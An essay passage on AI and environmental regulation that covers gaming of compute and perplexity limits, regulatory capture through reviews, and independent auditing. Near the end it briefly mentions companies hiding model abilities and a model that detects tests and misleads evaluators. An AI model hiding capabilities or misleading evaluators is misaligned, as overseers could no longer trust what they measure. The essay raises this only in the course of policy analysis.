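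The failure to count later training may be the more serious problem because companies need not cheat to take advantage of it. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that, among models anyone can download, ability at a given perplexity has risen about half as fast as the ability of the best models. If that held for the leading companies, a strict limit could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether it would hold, particularly once companies could no longer improve their models through pretraining.

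OpenAI and Anthropic are competitors, so each has an interest in which measure the industry adopts. Larsen and colleagues, forecasters at the AI Futures Project, accept that companies could game perplexity but still favour the limit, provided an independent third party judges compliance. They expect auditors to catch blatant gaming, after which the companies could amend the standard. That seems reasonable for a first indicator, though it would need amending often.

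The dispute also revealed a possible weakness in laws that rely on computing thresholds. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some of the most advanced, with fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law on advanced models. If the state counts operations the same way, those models would fall below the threshold. This could happen without anyone gaming the rule, because developers always want to achieve more with less computing.

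### The regulator as judge of its own rule

Regulators can also choose convenient indicators, especially when they report on their own success. The invented incident-reporting agency found 24 repeats among 80 serious incidents in the year before its rule and 24 among 120 in the year after. It could announce that the share of repeats had fallen by a third. Critics could reply that the number of repeats hadn't changed, or that serious incidents had risen by half. All three statements are true, but an agency that chose its indicator after seeing the figures would probably choose the first.

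AI companies that set limits for themselves have the same conflict of interest. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) explain in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI measured the perplexity of 13 of its models on text from its own codebase. Anthropic also used its own code, so nobody can directly compare the two companies' figures. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily assemble a shared test.

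Reviews also give organised interests repeated chances to change a rule. Suppose a safety rule costs five companies €10 million each and is worth €20 to each of five million people. Its benefits are twice its costs, but each company would willingly spend €200,000 on lawyers and economists to fight it at a review, while nobody would spend that much to protect a €20 benefit. The economist Mancur Olson explained this imbalance in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A patients' association might raise €200,000 once, but if the agency reviewed the rule every two years for twenty years, the association would need €2 million to take part every time.

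In Colorado, the Chamber of Commerce commented on the draft rules on 4 September and again on 26 October, when it acknowledged that the second draft included constructive changes in response to the September comments. Those changes may well have been improvements, since companies often know best which requirements are unworkable. But a small tenants' group might not have had the staff to respond twice in eight weeks. In the first yearly review of the EU's AI Act, companies sent almost three times as many replies as civil society groups.

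A permanent rule isn't necessarily safer from capture. If companies shaped the original rule, leaving it alone preserves the advantage they gained. Reviews also give their opponents a chance to seek changes, and environmental campaigners have used the American air quality reviews to demand stricter limits. The risk of capture is greatest when reviews are frequent and technical and nobody pays for those opponents to take part.

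### What the remedies give up

A regulator can promise to change the main requirement only at set intervals. If it fixed the power station's allowance for five years and then reset it to actual emissions, the one-tonne filter would be worth €417 to the owner instead of €183. Britain has long regulated water and energy companies in a similar way, fixing price controls for several years so that companies have a reason to cut costs.

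However, fixed intervals lead firms to delay investment until after the next review. Equipment costing €10 million has five guaranteed years of use if a factory buys it just after a review, but only one if it buys it a year before the next. The agency could avoid this by giving four years' notice of any change, which would guarantee all equipment at least four years of use. But the public would then wait four years for every improvement, which is too long for a fast-moving technology. The agency also needs an exception for emergencies, but the wider it is, the less firms can rely on the guarantee.

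Another remedy is to let firms keep using equipment that met the old rule. This prevents waste, but it exposes the public to the old risk for longer and favours established firms over new ones. American clean air law long exempted existing power stations from many of the standards for new ones, which gave owners a reason to keep old plants running. Compensating firms for replacing their equipment would avoid that problem, but taxpayers would pay for it, and a firm that expects full compensation has no reason to avoid buying equipment it knows will soon be obsolete. It is usually better to let firms keep their old equipment for a limited time. If the factory could use its equipment for at least five years, the rule would cost it no more than €2 million a year.

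Fixing indicators in advance stops an agency from choosing whichever figure looks best, but firms then know exactly which figures to game. To reduce this problem, the agency can publish what it measures but keep secret which firms it will inspect or which questions a test will contain. He recommends random inspections but warns against using hidden variation to create secret law. Firms should know the legal limit even if they don't know when an inspector will come. The agency should also keep a separate measure of actual harm, such as hospital records, that firms can't easily influence. If the harm is rare, the agency will need years of data to detect any change.

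Outside evaluators are the best protection against self-assessment. Kaplan suggests in a post that AI companies have evaluators working inside them and also use independent testers, according to The Rupture Brief. Larsen and colleagues would have auditors check for gaming of perplexity by reading the training methods and data, and perhaps by training the model further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. Companies would have to reveal valuable secrets, and few outsiders have the skills for this work. Someone other than the company should choose and pay the evaluators, as with the auditors in Gujarat. A model that detects the test could still mislead a fully independent evaluator.

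None of this helps people who can't afford to attend a review. An agency could pay groups that represent them, though it would have to decide which groups deserve the money and might prefer those friendly to it. It could also review related rules together, so that a small group has to prepare only once every few years. That would delay some corrections, but it may let a group with two employees take part when it otherwise couldn't.
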